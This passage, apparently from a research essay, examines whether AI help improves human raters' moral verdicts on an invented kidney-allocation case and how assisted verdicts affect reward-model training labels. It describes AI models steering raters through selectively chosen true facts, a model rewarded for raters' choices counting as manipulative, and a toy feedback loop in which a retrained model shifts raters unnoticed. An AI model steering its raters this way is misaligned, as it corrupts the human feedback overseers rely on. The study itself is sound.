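The two successful warnings were specific. One told people which way the model leaned, and the other told them how often it made mistakes. A rater who reads only that a model may be biased doesn't know which way to correct. Knowledge of AI may help too. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* describes experiments in which 299 Republicans and Democrats used deliberately biased versions of ChatGPT, and suggests that people who know more about AI may be harder to sway.

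But a warning that reduces persuasion doesn't necessarily improve judgment. In the economics experiment, ChatGPT's arguments supported what most experts believe, so the warning made people less likely to accept a view that was probably correct. They seem to have discounted the source instead of checking the claims. A rater deciding who gets a kidney, after reading that the model favours younger patients, might ignore an accurate survival figure because it supports the younger patient, or choose the older patient to compensate.

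An experimenter could test for this by adding a warning to Lyu's design. Raters would discuss kidney cases with a chatbot that favors moral rules or one that favors consequences. Both chatbots would give the same accurate prognosis, and some raters in each group would be told which way their chatbot leans. A useful warning would bring the two groups' judgments closer together without making either group less likely to remember and use the prognosis. If the warning also made raters stop using the prognosis, the developer would do better to reduce the model's leaning before giving it to raters.

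## When a shift counts as an improvement

In the economics experiment, expert opinion gave some basis for judging whether the warning had helped. Nobody has comparable expertise about which of two patients should get a kidney. So if a developer finds that AI help has changed raters' verdicts, it needs some other reason to call the new verdicts better. Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested several tests, and an invented case shows what each can detect.

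### Two true accounts and two verdicts

Mara, a rater, reads the short description of Patients A and B and flips a coin. She thinks that urgency and years of life both matter, but she has never had to decide how much weight to give each. Suppose she then learns from Model X that a transplant would give A 18 more years of life on average and B 11, and that A's two children are still young. She gives the kidney to A. Suppose instead she learns from Model Y that a transplant would raise B's chance of surviving five years from 20% to 80%, and A's only from 80% to 95%, and that B has waited five years longer. She gives it to B.

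X and Y make only true statements, and neither model recommends a patient. They can still move people in opposite directions by mentioning different facts. Lyu's two chatbots also moved people in opposite directions, but they argued from opposed moral theories.

Mara's choice of a coin flip was shaped by outside influences, as her two later verdicts were, so it isn't a neutral answer that they distorted. Whoever wrote the description mentioned A's children and left out how each patient was doing on dialysis. Different wording or a bad night's sleep might have changed her answer. Because the case was close, she might well have answered differently if someone had asked her again. A developer who discards every assisted verdict removes the model's influence but leaves these other influences in place.

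The preference for leaving people as they are also causes problems in formal work. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) models situations in which an AI's actions change what people want. One cautious standard it considers allows an AI only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences in the model. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) points out that doing nothing always meets this standard, so a system that followed it would often do nothing. For Mara, that could mean never learning that B will probably die within five years on dialysis.

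### Errors by the rater's own standards

The least controversial test is whether the help corrected something the rater would call a mistake. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg rely on this test when they count a verdict as better because it takes in information the rater considers relevant. Philosophers sometimes give the example of someone about to drink a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin. Once the person learns what is in the glass, they no longer want to drink it, and few people would call that manipulation.

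In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) explains that informed desires should count for more than uninformed ones because information gives people a more accurate idea of what an option would be like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The organizers might vary the order of the flavours, so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same one, and have the taster cleanse their palate in between. They can do this without knowing or caring which flavour will win.

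Sobel was answering the philosopher David Enoch, who asked why anyone who thinks that desires *make* things good should bother to improve the desires first. We check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a watch with a flat battery would be as accurate as any other. Enoch concluded that improving the conditions of judgment makes sense only if there is a correct answer for the judgment to track. Sobel replied that a desire based on a false picture of an option isn't really a response to that option, so there is a reason to correct the picture even if no independent answer exists.

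The reply is persuasive for ice cream, where the taster is the only authority. Sobel limits his argument to what is good for the person who has the desires. In the kidney case Mara's own good isn't at stake, and A and B could reasonably deny that her standards settle which of them gets the kidney. A rater who sincerely thought that older people's lives were worth little could read an accurate survival table, correct every factual mistake, and still reach an ugly verdict. A verdict that passes this test expresses the rater's values more accurately, which is worth having, but it can still be wrong.

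The test also assumes that raters have standards definite enough for their judgments to be mistaken. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote its goal in one identifiable place, where anyone could read it and check the robot's choices against it. People instead have a jumble of feelings, habits and principles, and help with a hard case may determine what they value as well as inform them about how to get it.

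Mara lacked several facts that she considers relevant, and each model gave her some of them. Both shifts count as improvements if the developer looks only at what she learned, but neither does if the developer looks at what she still doesn't know. After reading X's account, she doesn't know how badly B is doing on dialysis, and after reading Y's, she doesn't know that A would gain more years.

A stricter version of the test would count a shift as a correction only if the rater also keeps the new verdict after seeing the relevant facts that the model left out. The developer can check this by showing Mara the whole table. If she then settles on B and can point to the figure that decided it, Y's account probably corrected an error and X's probably introduced one. If she is still torn after seeing all the figures, she is no longer making a factual mistake and her standards don't determine which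 patient to choose, so neither model corrected anything by moving her away from the coin flip.

### What the rater endorses later

Someone who regrets a verdict a month later has probably noticed something wrong with how they reached it. One possible test of improvement is therefore to ask raters later whether they still stand by the verdict and the help that led to it. This lets raters judge their own improvement and gives momentary pressure time to wear off.

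Kanwal and Tran give a formal version, which they call reflective endorsement. They describe a whole course of interaction, or trajectory, $\tau$. At each time $t$ it includes the state of the world, the person's preferences $\theta_t$, the person's beliefs $b_t$, what the AI does and how it presents things. The person's dissatisfaction with the trajectory is

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\, \theta_T),$$

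where $\theta_T$ stands for the preferences the person has at the end. $D_{\text{refl}}$ is high if the person, looking back with those preferences, would rather that some readily available part of the trajectory had gone differently. The AI may follow a policy only if this dissatisfaction stays within a set tolerance.

The weakness is in $\theta_T$. The trajectory includes the AI's influence, and the AI's influence helps to produce the final preferences, so the process under judgment has also produced the judge. A simple way to fill in the formula shows the consequence. Let $V_c$ be the value that Mara finally gives to helping the patient she chose, and $V_r$ the value she gives to helping the other one, and let

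$$D_{\text{refl}} = \max(0,\; V_r - V_c).$$

Suppose X's account convinces Mara that years of life matter most. Looking back, she judges her choice of A correct and scores her dissatisfaction as zero. If Y's account had instead convinced her that urgency matters most, she would judge her choice of B correct and give the same score. A model that completely persuaded her of anything would therefore get a perfect score, while one that left her with reasonable doubts could do worse.

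Kanwal and Tran know that influence can corrupt the signal. They write that when interaction constructs preferences, the AI system becomes part of the process that generates the signals it optimizes. They therefore combine endorsement with other constraints. One limits how far the AI may move a person's preferences compared with a baseline policy $\pi_0$, such as minimal intervention:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B,$$

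where $d$ is a measure of distance, $\pi$ is the policy the AI follows and $B$ is an influence budget. They also cap the change at each step. Another constraint requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences should not, on average, grow.

These additions would rule out some abuses, such as lying to Mara or drastically changing her values. But they give no way to choose between X and Y. Both models made her beliefs more accurate, and if they moved her preferences equally far in opposite directions, any budget that limits the size of a shift permits either both shifts or neither. Carroll and colleagues similarly compared eight natural definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and found that each either may permit undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical.

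A developer can make a rater's endorsement more informative by making sure it doesn't depend only on the help she is judging. After Mara reads X's account and chooses A, the developer could show her Y's account before asking whether she stands by her choice. She would then know what X left out. The developer could also ask her, before the help begins, what kinds of influence she would accept. For example, she might want to learn survival figures but not want a model to pick the ones that suit its own view. Neither step would make her judgment perfectly independent. Regret is useful evidence even without these steps, because a rater who rejects the help after receiving it does so in spite of its influence.

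### Agreement between models

Comparing Mara's two afternoons shows why the help should be repeated with different models and in different orders. A shift should count as an improvement only if raters reach the same verdict each time, because a verdict that depends on which model helped or which fact came last is a poor guide to anything about the patients.

Disagreement between models is good evidence of a problem, but agreement is much weaker evidence that there is none. Two models may emphasize the same facts because those facts matter most, or because their developers trained them on much of the same text and with similar feedback.

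Researchers have measured such overlap in models that judge questions with known or agreed answers. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models judged about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A standard formula converts the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between the errors of $k$ judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

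$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}.$$

Nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an equivalent of 3.51 independent judges for ten open-weight models whose errors correlated at 0.206. Changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

For a test that uses two models, suppose that a right verdict exists and that help from either model leads raters to it 70% of the time. If both models lead raters to the same verdict, and their errors correlate at $\rho$, the odds that the verdict is right are

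$$\frac{0.7^2 + 0.21\rho}{0.3^2 + 0.21\rho}.$$

If the two models' errors are independent, their agreement raises the probability that the verdict is right from 70% to about 84%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the probability rises only to 77%. If they always make the same mistakes, it stays at 70%.

Nobody can calculate $\rho$ for moral errors without an answer key, but studies of moral judgment give some reason to expect a good deal of overlap between models. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) compared older models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families and found "markedly similar" moral profiles. The models mostly chose options based on care and fairness, and rarely those based on loyalty or sanctity, though their answers also changed with the phrasing of the question. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that frontier models agreed with one another about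 the moral grounds for a judgment more than human annotators agreed with one another. Models and humans overlapped much less, and least on principles of duty, at 0.235 on a scale where 1 means that both selected exactly the same principles. Several models could therefore all leave out a principle that many people would have raised.

Having one model check another's work doesn't help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges tend to accept a wrong answer when they would have given it themselves, and are especially lenient toward models from the same provider.

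Independent agreement would require sources that are likely to go wrong in different ways. The developer could choose one model that usually favours younger patients when asked for its own verdict and another that usually favours older ones. If raters reach the same verdict with either, a leaning shared by the models is less likely to explain the agreement. Some of the accounts could also come from people, such as kidney doctors, patients on dialysis and those who reject the idea of comparing patients at all. The developer should also test the sources on medical questions with known answers, to see whether they make the same factual errors.

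This would still not guarantee a correct verdict, since whole societies have agreed on moral mistakes. A verdict that doesn't depend on reading order can also be wrong. If Mara chooses B whichever account she reads first, the order didn't determine her choice, but she might have chosen differently had she known something that both accounts omit.

### Responding to good reasons and not to bad ones

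Raters who respond to reasons should change their verdicts for good reasons but not for bad ones. The laptop experiment was partly encouraging because people rejected a recommendation that came with absurd reasons, though good reasons had no significant advantage over no reasons. For kidney verdicts, a developer would want raters to respond to an accurate prognosis and ignore irrelevant facts, such as B sharing a birthday with the surgeon.

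Carlsmith discusses a related idea, that if a speaker could convince you of anything, being convinced by them is a dubious reason to change your values. This idea doesn't cover every case. People grow attached to whichever town they were born in, and most don't consider this brainwashing. Conversely, he imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists through what it says. An altruist who hears about the novel may regard reading it as a kind of brainwashing, while someone who has read it may think it showed them a better way to live. A developer who asked both whether the novel improves its readers could therefore get opposite answers.

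The difficulty with this test is that somebody has to sort the reasons into good and bad. If the developer does the sorting, it will be marking raters against its own moral view. For example, raters who move toward A will seem to be reasoning well if the developer classes A's children as a good reason, but gullible if it classes them as irrelevant.

The developer can avoid part of this problem by changing a fact and checking whether raters' judgments change with it, which requires no opinion about how much urgency should count. One group of raters reads that B will probably die within five years on dialysis and that A will probably survive. Another group reads the same text with the two prognoses swapped, clearly labelled as hypothetical so that nobody is misinformed. Suppose the original text moves 25 in every 100 raters toward B. If the swapped version still moves 20 toward B, even though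 urgency now favours A, most of the effect does not come from the prognosis. If it moves 20 toward A instead, raters are following the content.

Mara would pass this test with both models, because she would reverse her verdict if the figures in either account were swapped. She responds sensibly to the reasons she sees, and she reaches opposite verdicts because each model shows her different reasons. The test can detect raters who don't think about what they read, but not a model that gives a thoughtful rater only half of what she needs.

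### Manipulation and open influence

The developer could judge a shift by how the model influenced the rater, and reject it if the model concealed what it was doing or bypassed the rater's judgment. People who disagree about everything else in the kidney case might still agree that nobody should trick Mara into a verdict.

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Some define it as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, as when a sad photograph changes someone's mind where an argument should have. But vivid images can also help people grasp what an outcome would be like. Others define it as hidden influence. That definition covers Teng's chatbot, which called itself neutral while pushing people's ratings in a set direction, but a guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target sees what is happening.

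The philosopher Moti Gorin argues that a manipulator can work entirely through good reasons. The influence is still manipulative if the manipulator doesn't choose those reasons for being good, and would have used bad ones if they had worked better. This is the most useful definition for a model that supplies raters with facts and arguments. Such a model manipulates a rater if its instructions or training lead it to choose what to write for the effect on the rater's verdict, regardless of whether it gives the rater good grounds for that verdict. A developer can inspect the instructions and the training objective, so the definition doesn't require the model to have intentions.

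If a developer rewarded X for every rater who chose A, X's account of the 18 years and the two children would be manipulative, even though it is entirely true. If X mentions years of life only because medical texts often do, nobody has manipulated Mara, but her verdict still depends on a choice of facts that she didn't make and can't see. Showing that she wasn't manipulated is therefore not enough to show that her verdict improved.

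Disclosure sets a higher standard. The developer could tell Mara which facts the model had, which ones it left out and what its designers had rewarded it for, and then ask whether she keeps her verdict. If she drops it once she understands how the model influenced her, she was probably not persuaded by the merits of its case. Since people may overreact to a warning, the disclosure should name the missing fact so that Mara can weigh it, as in "The model did not mention five-year survival, which is 20% for B on dialysis."

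### When the verdict is right but the rater only deferred

Suppose Y had recommended B, which is the right choice, and Mara had agreed because she thought Y was reliable. The developer would have the correct verdict, but many philosophers would say that something is still missing.

The philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that something is wrong from understanding why it is wrong. In one of her examples, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat, and a friend whose judgment she trusts tells her that it is wrong. Eleanor believes the friend and thinks no further about it. Hills allows that Eleanor might gain knowledge this way, as people do from a reliable encyclopedia. But Eleanor can't explain in her own words why eating meat is wrong, or work out whether the same applies to a slightly different case, such as eating shellfish. For Hills, moral understanding consists largely of such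 abilities. Such understanding matters because a good person acts for the reasons that make an act right, and someone who only knows the conclusion doesn't have those reasons.

To apply this account, the developer can give Mara a new case without help after she has chosen B. In the new case, the younger patient is about to die and the older one is stable. If she understood that B's urgency was the reason, she should at least lean toward the younger patient. If she had only picked up that the model favours the older patient, she may choose the older one again or not know what to do.

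Deference also has serious defenders. Enoch argues that when a mistake would harm other people, refusing to follow a more reliable adviser puts them at greater risk for the sake of one's own moral achievement. If someone will die because of a bad decision, insisting on working it out alone seems self-indulgent. Defenders also point out that people often ask wise friends for moral advice, and that knowing when to listen is part of good judgment.

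Hills and Enoch can both be largely right. Someone making their own decision, with good evidence that an adviser is more reliable, may have to defer and still lack something by doing so. A rater's position is different because Enoch's argument depends on the adviser's reliability, and in partial idealization nobody has yet shown that the model is a reliable judge of who should get a kidney. Mara's agreement isn't evidence of its reliability if she agreed only because the model recommended B.

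The objection to deference is weaker for facts. Hardly anyone thinks Mara has to collect her own survival data. She can take the 20% figure on trust and still understand why it matters, as long as she weighs it herself.

### Old objections to idealized judges

Each of the tests relies on an improved version of the rater, whether better informed, looking back later or aware of how the help worked. Philosophers have criticized such idealized selves for decades, mostly when discussing what is good for a person. The theories they criticize usually claim that an ideal self's preferences *make* things good, whereas a developer only needs a verdict that is better than the one raters gave before. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post about extrapolating people's values, similarly distinguishes saying what goodness is from finding a workable approximation to it, and adds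 that some criticisms may apply to the approximation too.

Richard Brandt held that something is good if a person would still desire it after repeatedly and vividly representing all the relevant facts. Velleman (1988) objected in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that people can represent the same fact in different ways, with different effects on what they want. For example, a picture, a statistic and a story about one patient may all convey the same risk. The objection also applies to partial idealization, because a model that supplies facts to raters must still choose between percentage points and relative risks, and more information cannot settle which description is ideal.

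Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raised two objections, which Norlin (1995) explains in a short review. The first is that a fully informed adviser might lack authority for the actual person because it might need emotional capacities that the person lacks. For instance, the adviser must empathize with someone's friends to grasp how much that person hurts them by listing their faults, but a person without empathy may not care what an empathetic adviser wants. The second is that the adviser may be impossible. To appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one from the inside, it would have to become such different people that it would have no personality of its own left from which to prefer either.

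Norlin notes that both objections target *full* information. A theory that requires a person to know only what they are capable of knowing might avoid them. Mara is still recognizably the same person after reading a table, so Rosati's doubts mostly don't apply to partial idealization. They could apply if a long dialogue were designed to change what raters are able to feel.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the full-information approach "unworkable", though in 2009 he defended the general rationale for idealizing. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum reconstruction of the 1994 argument, divides the possible advisers into two kinds. One lives through the alternative lives in sequence, so what it learned from earlier lives can change how it experiences later ones. The other forgets each life before starting the next, and its judgments at different times may conflict.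 Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's deeper worry that the limits these theories remove help shape people's ability to value things. Murphy suggests that a theory that requires less information might avoid the criticism.

Raters keep most of their human limits, so Sobel's deeper worry hardly affects them. But order still matters on a small scale. Mara has to read either X's account or Y's first, and the one she reads first affects how she takes in the other. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) is a recent example of philosophers still defending informed preferences, though with qualifications.

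Carlsmith's objections about the choice of ideal fit Mara's case closely. He asks how anyone could choose the right procedure for idealizing a person. If people choose it using their actual attitudes, they may disagree with themselves about which procedure to trust, or trust a bad one. If they choose it using their idealized attitudes, the choice is circular, like asking voters to choose the best voting system by using the best voting system. A procedure can also gain approval too easily, because people who come out of it with new values will often be glad they went through it.

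He also argues that the result may be indeterminate, because the same person could read the same books in a different order, or meet different friends, and end up with different but equally well-informed values. Finally, he worries that someone who always tries to work out what an ideal self would want may never decide anything. Even the ideal self would have to choose without a further ideal self to consult.

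Partial idealization avoids only some of these problems. Circularity matters less because the developer isn't trying to define what is right, and can improve Mara's verdict in small steps she would accept beforehand, such as correcting a survival figure. But someone still has to choose the mix of facts, arguments and time to reflect, and no fact about kidneys shows which mix is best. The verdict is also just as indeterminate, since X and Y lead her to different verdicts without any error. Raters can still be passive too, because answering "what would a well-informed person say?" means making a prediction rather than taking a position. Developers should instead ask "what should happen?", which requires a position, and accept "I can't decide" as a reply.

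### How moral realists, constructivists and anti-realists read the shifts

What someone makes of Mara's two verdicts also depends on what they think moral judgments are about.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If B should get the kidney, X's account moved Mara away from the truth and Y's moved her toward it. But it may instead be true that A should get it, or that only a lottery is fair. For a realist, the reason to improve the conditions in which Mara judges is the same as in Enoch's watch example, to make her judgments more accurate. On this view, independent agreement is evidence of the truth, but Mara's satisfaction with her own verdict counts for little unless people who are satisfied in this way tend to be right. The difficulty is that nobody has a separate record of the correct moral answers to check her verdict against, as they could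 check a watch against another clock.

Constructivists hold that a moral answer is correct because the right reasoning procedure produces it, for example a search for principles that nobody affected could reasonably reject. For them, a fair hearing for A and B is part of what makes a verdict correct, as well as a way to find it. A constructivist of this kind would dismiss both of Mara's verdicts, even if one happens to match the final answer, because X left out B's strongest claim and Y left out A's. Mara would have to hear both claims and then decide on grounds she could defend to the patient who loses. The constructivist then has to defend the choice of procedure, which raises Carlsmith's question about circularity again.

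Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of the realist's kind. Some think that moral judgments express attitudes, and others think that they are failed attempts to describe moral facts. An anti-realist can still say that Mara was wrong about B's prognosis, and that her verdict improved by a standard that she or the developer accepts. But if she has seen the whole table and still leans one way after X's account and the other way after Y's, there may be nothing left for her to discover, including which verdict she really held. She can still choose one and take responsibility for the choice.

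The realist, the constructivist and the anti-realist can all agree that a verdict gets worse if it comes to depend on a false survival rate, and better when someone corrects the figure. They disagree about how to respond to a rater who has every relevant figure but whose answer still depends on which model she talked to. The realist would keep looking for evidence, the constructivist would question whether she had considered both patients fairly, and the anti-realist could accept that she has no settled view for the developer to record.

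## Using assisted verdicts as training labels

A developer running a labelling task has to record Mara's case as A, B or "undecided", or drop it, even if philosophers still disagree about her two verdicts. That choice affects what the reward model learns.

A labelling pipeline is the series of steps that produces a stored label for each case. In a simple one, several raters judge each case and the developer stores the majority verdict. An AI model can help the raters, give its own verdicts, or select which raters should look at a case again.

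### Helping raters or combining separate ratings

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes two ways of using AI to get better labels. In rater assistance, an AI points out flaws or does part of the work, and the rater then judges. In hybridization, people and an AI rate separately, and the developer combines their ratings. Partial idealization is a kind of rater assistance, because the stored verdict still comes from a person.

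The researchers tested both methods on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. High-quality raters had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine agreed with these marks 87.7% of the time, while the majority vote of people recruited online agreed 80.6% of the time. The fact-checker rated each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching ratings as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and the people were right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

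Helping the raters with the 280 uncertain sentences raised accuracy again, to 91.3%, which implies that they judged roughly 85% of those sentences correctly. Search results and quoted evidence worked best, while raters who also saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence relied on the AI too much. This favours giving moral raters facts without a recommendation, though the facts could settle the question in this experiment and may not in the kidney case. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. A developer who tests a fact sheet on new raters should therefore test it again once they have practice.

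Hybridization is harder to apply to moral labels. Jain and colleagues had an answer key, so they could check that people did better than the AI where its confidence was low. A model that gives the kidney to the younger patient in all 50 of its answers is consistent but may still be wrong. The cases where its answers vary may well be close calls, where raters also waver most.

In an online discussion of the work, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition the source of information about human values, even if that information is hard to elicit. Some human input therefore remains necessary to check what an AI has learned. A commenter objected that people's conclusions depend on what they happen to have read and how someone framed the arguments. He would rather have an AI learn an account of human values that is robust to this inconsistency than try to make people more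 accurate. His objection is strong against a developer who stores one assisted verdict per rater as the improved answer, but weaker if the developer repeats the help with different models and records how much the answers vary.

A larger test was less encouraging than the fact-checking study. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on tasks from eight datasets. Combining separate human and AI ratings was, on average, little better than using the better of the two alone. With assistance, raters corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. This can happen when people accept more of the AI's answers and most of those answers are right. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this problem, and moral questions have no overall accuracy to check. If the model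 assisting the raters regularly leaves out time on the waiting list, they may stop noticing the omission, and their labels would not reveal it.

### Checking an answer can increase confidence in it

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied both in people checking a model's work.

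Their main experiment had 106 British freelancers, who each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read an answer by GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always right. Their confidence in its answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model.

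Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The questions made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting every answer. Domain experts later judged that, when GPT-4 was wrong, only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

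The experiment had no group that did the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer, so confirmation bias may not explain the whole rise. On the questions that mislead GPT-4, the material easiest to find online may also mislead people. The participants were also working outside their fields, and raters might check a claim about waiting lists better than one about surgery.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people talking to a model did better than either people or the model alone. On the general-knowledge questions, participants who got the answer right had exchanged fewer messages with the model. They may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy can produce a better team score without anyone catching the model's mistakes.

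For moral labels, this is a reason to collect the unaided verdict before raters learn anything about the model's view. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people over-relied on an AI less when they had to decide before seeing its advice. Collecting the unaided verdict first won't remove the problem, since about a third of the answers in Tamura and colleagues' trolley experiment switched sides after a counterargument.

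### What suggestions do to subjective labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, used a task with more room for interpretation than those studies, whose labels had right answers. They had 410 crowdworkers tag excerpts from recorded community conversations, mostly discussions in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccines. For the New York excerpts, annotators chose from 20 tags, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people tagged each excerpt. Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw tags suggested by GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 3.1.

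Without suggestions, the majority of annotators applied 40% of the tags that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, they applied 81 to 87%, depending on how the screen displayed the suggestions. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this increase. The tag for people who based their vaccine decision on data appeared on 4 of the 200 excerpts without help and on 19 with it. Someone using the assisted labels to study what motivated the city's residents would have reached a different conclusion.

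The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better at the task. Schroeder and colleagues scored its tags with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds tags that aren't in the answer key or misses tags that are. The same GPT-4 tags had an average F1 of 0.47 when unaided annotators supplied the key and 0.79 when the annotators had seen GPT-4's suggestions. On one tag, F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

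A model can inflate agreement among annotators, which developers often treat as a sign of good labels. In the experiment, all five unaided annotators agreed with 8% of GPT-4's tags. When the screen highlighted the tags in advance, all five agreed with 38%. People who see the same suggestion don't judge independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are good.

Llama's score against the annotators it had helped rose by a similar amount, from 0.44 to 0.79. This comes close to a model swap, but the main comparison scores each model only against the people it assisted. Separating the shift common to both models from the shift specific to each would also require scoring GPT-4 against the people Llama helped, and Llama against the people GPT-4 helped. The two models' tags matched each other (0.62) better than either matched the unaided annotators, so part of the shift was probably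 shared.

Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to interviews about AI policy in India, each working on one document with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. Their average agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa to correct for agreement expected by chance, was 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, whereas Schroeder's crowdworkers were no faster.

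An earlier stage of the same study is more worrying for moral raters. Two of the experts drew up a list of topics from scratch, and two started from GPT-4's list. The unaided pair ended up with 27 topics. The aided pair, who mostly merged or deleted GPT-4's suggestions instead of adding their own, ended up with 12. After discussion, all four agreed on a list of 20, five of which GPT-4 had missed, including policing and surveillance. With only two people in each group, chance could explain much of the difference. But raters who start from a model's list of considerations may similarly fail to think of one that the model left out.

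Tagging a conversation is not a moral judgment, and some of the annotators' shift toward the models' suggestions may have been an improvement, since someone choosing from 20 tags can easily overlook one that fits. The models were versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and early 2024. Annotators may have better reasons to accept a current model's suggestions, but if those suggestions are usually sensible, they also have less reason to look for the ones that aren't.

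### A second look for raters who disagree with the model

*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of moral labels collected with help from an AI model. The dataset pairs 8,444 generated images with 21,977 descriptions of something a person might do in the scene. Annotators in the United States and Britain rated how acceptable each action was from 1 to 5, and a model that could interpret the images rated the actions too. If the two ratings differed by at least one point, the interface asked the annotator to confirm or change their rating. The model couldn't overwrite the annotator's rating.

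Annotators took this second look at 5,284 scenarios (24.0%) and changed their ratings in 366 of them, or 6.9% of the second looks and less than 2% of all scenarios. When the researchers left out every reconfirmed case, their overall measure of how well models rank the scenarios changed by less than 0.01, so the procedure probably did little to distort the dataset as a whole.

The design still calls for care because only annotators who disagreed with the model had to reconsider. Some annotators will change their answers simply because they are asked to reconsider, so asking only those who disagreed will tend to move the ratings toward the model's. A developer can avoid this by also sending back a random sample of the ratings that matched the model's. If those annotators change their answers equally often, disagreement with the model probably isn't causing the changes, and asking both groups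 balances the effect.

The model also influenced which cases entered the dataset. When its rating was close to an annotator's, the interface asked the annotator to invent another action for the same image. A different model would have triggered these requests at different points. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run a controlled comparison with another model and can't rule out such effects.

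### A model trained on verdicts it helped to form

In MM-SCALE, the assisting model stayed fixed. A developer might instead train it on the verdicts it has influenced, then use the new version to help the next round of raters.

A toy calculation shows what can happen. All the numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that 0 means giving younger patients no extra priority and 10 means always putting them first. The raters start at 0 and the model at 10. After receiving help, raters move 40% of the way toward the model. The developer retrains the model until it matches their assisted verdict, and the raters keep half of their shift when they next judge unaided. If $h_t$ is the raters' unaided view in round $t$ and $m_t$ is the model's, then

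$$m_{t+1} = h_t + 0.4\,(m_t - h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t + 0.2\,(m_t - h_t).$$

The gap between the raters and the model shrinks to a fifth of its size each round, from 10 to 2 to 0.4. The raters move by a fifth of each gap, so in total they move $0.2 \times (10 + 2 + 0.4 + \dots) = 2.5$, and the model comes down to the same point.

| After round | Same raters, retrained model: raters | Same raters, retrained model: model | Fresh raters, retrained model: model | Same raters, fixed model: raters |
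|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 2.56 | 0.64 | 4.88 |
| Eventually | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 10 |

By the third round, the raters would have moved a quarter of the way to the model's original position, but a developer could easily miss this. The raters would agree almost perfectly with the model, and their assisted and unaided verdicts would be nearly identical, which would suggest that the help no longer influences them. The developer could detect the shift only by comparing the raters with people who had never received the help.

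If each round uses new raters, every group starts at 0 and pulls the model closer to 0, so the model eventually returns there. A developer who stops after one round still has a model at 4. If the model is never retrained, the same raters drift to 10.

Having a different model supply the help therefore doesn't remove the influence. If that model stays at 10 and the raters are new each time, the model in training learns a verdict of 4 in every round. If the same raters return, they drift toward 10, and so does the model in training. But a separate supplier keeps the source of the influence constant, so the developer can measure the influence and then partly offset it by switching to a supplier with a different leaning.

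The calculation leaves out most of what happens in a real pipeline. It assumes that help only moves raters toward the model's position, but accurate facts may move them elsewhere. It also doesn't show which number is right. If the raters were at 0 because they didn't know the patients' prognoses, a return to 0 would be a loss. The assumption that half of the shift lasts is a guess, though in Lyu and colleagues' experiment more than half of the gap between the two chatbots' groups remained after two weeks.

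### When training rewards approval

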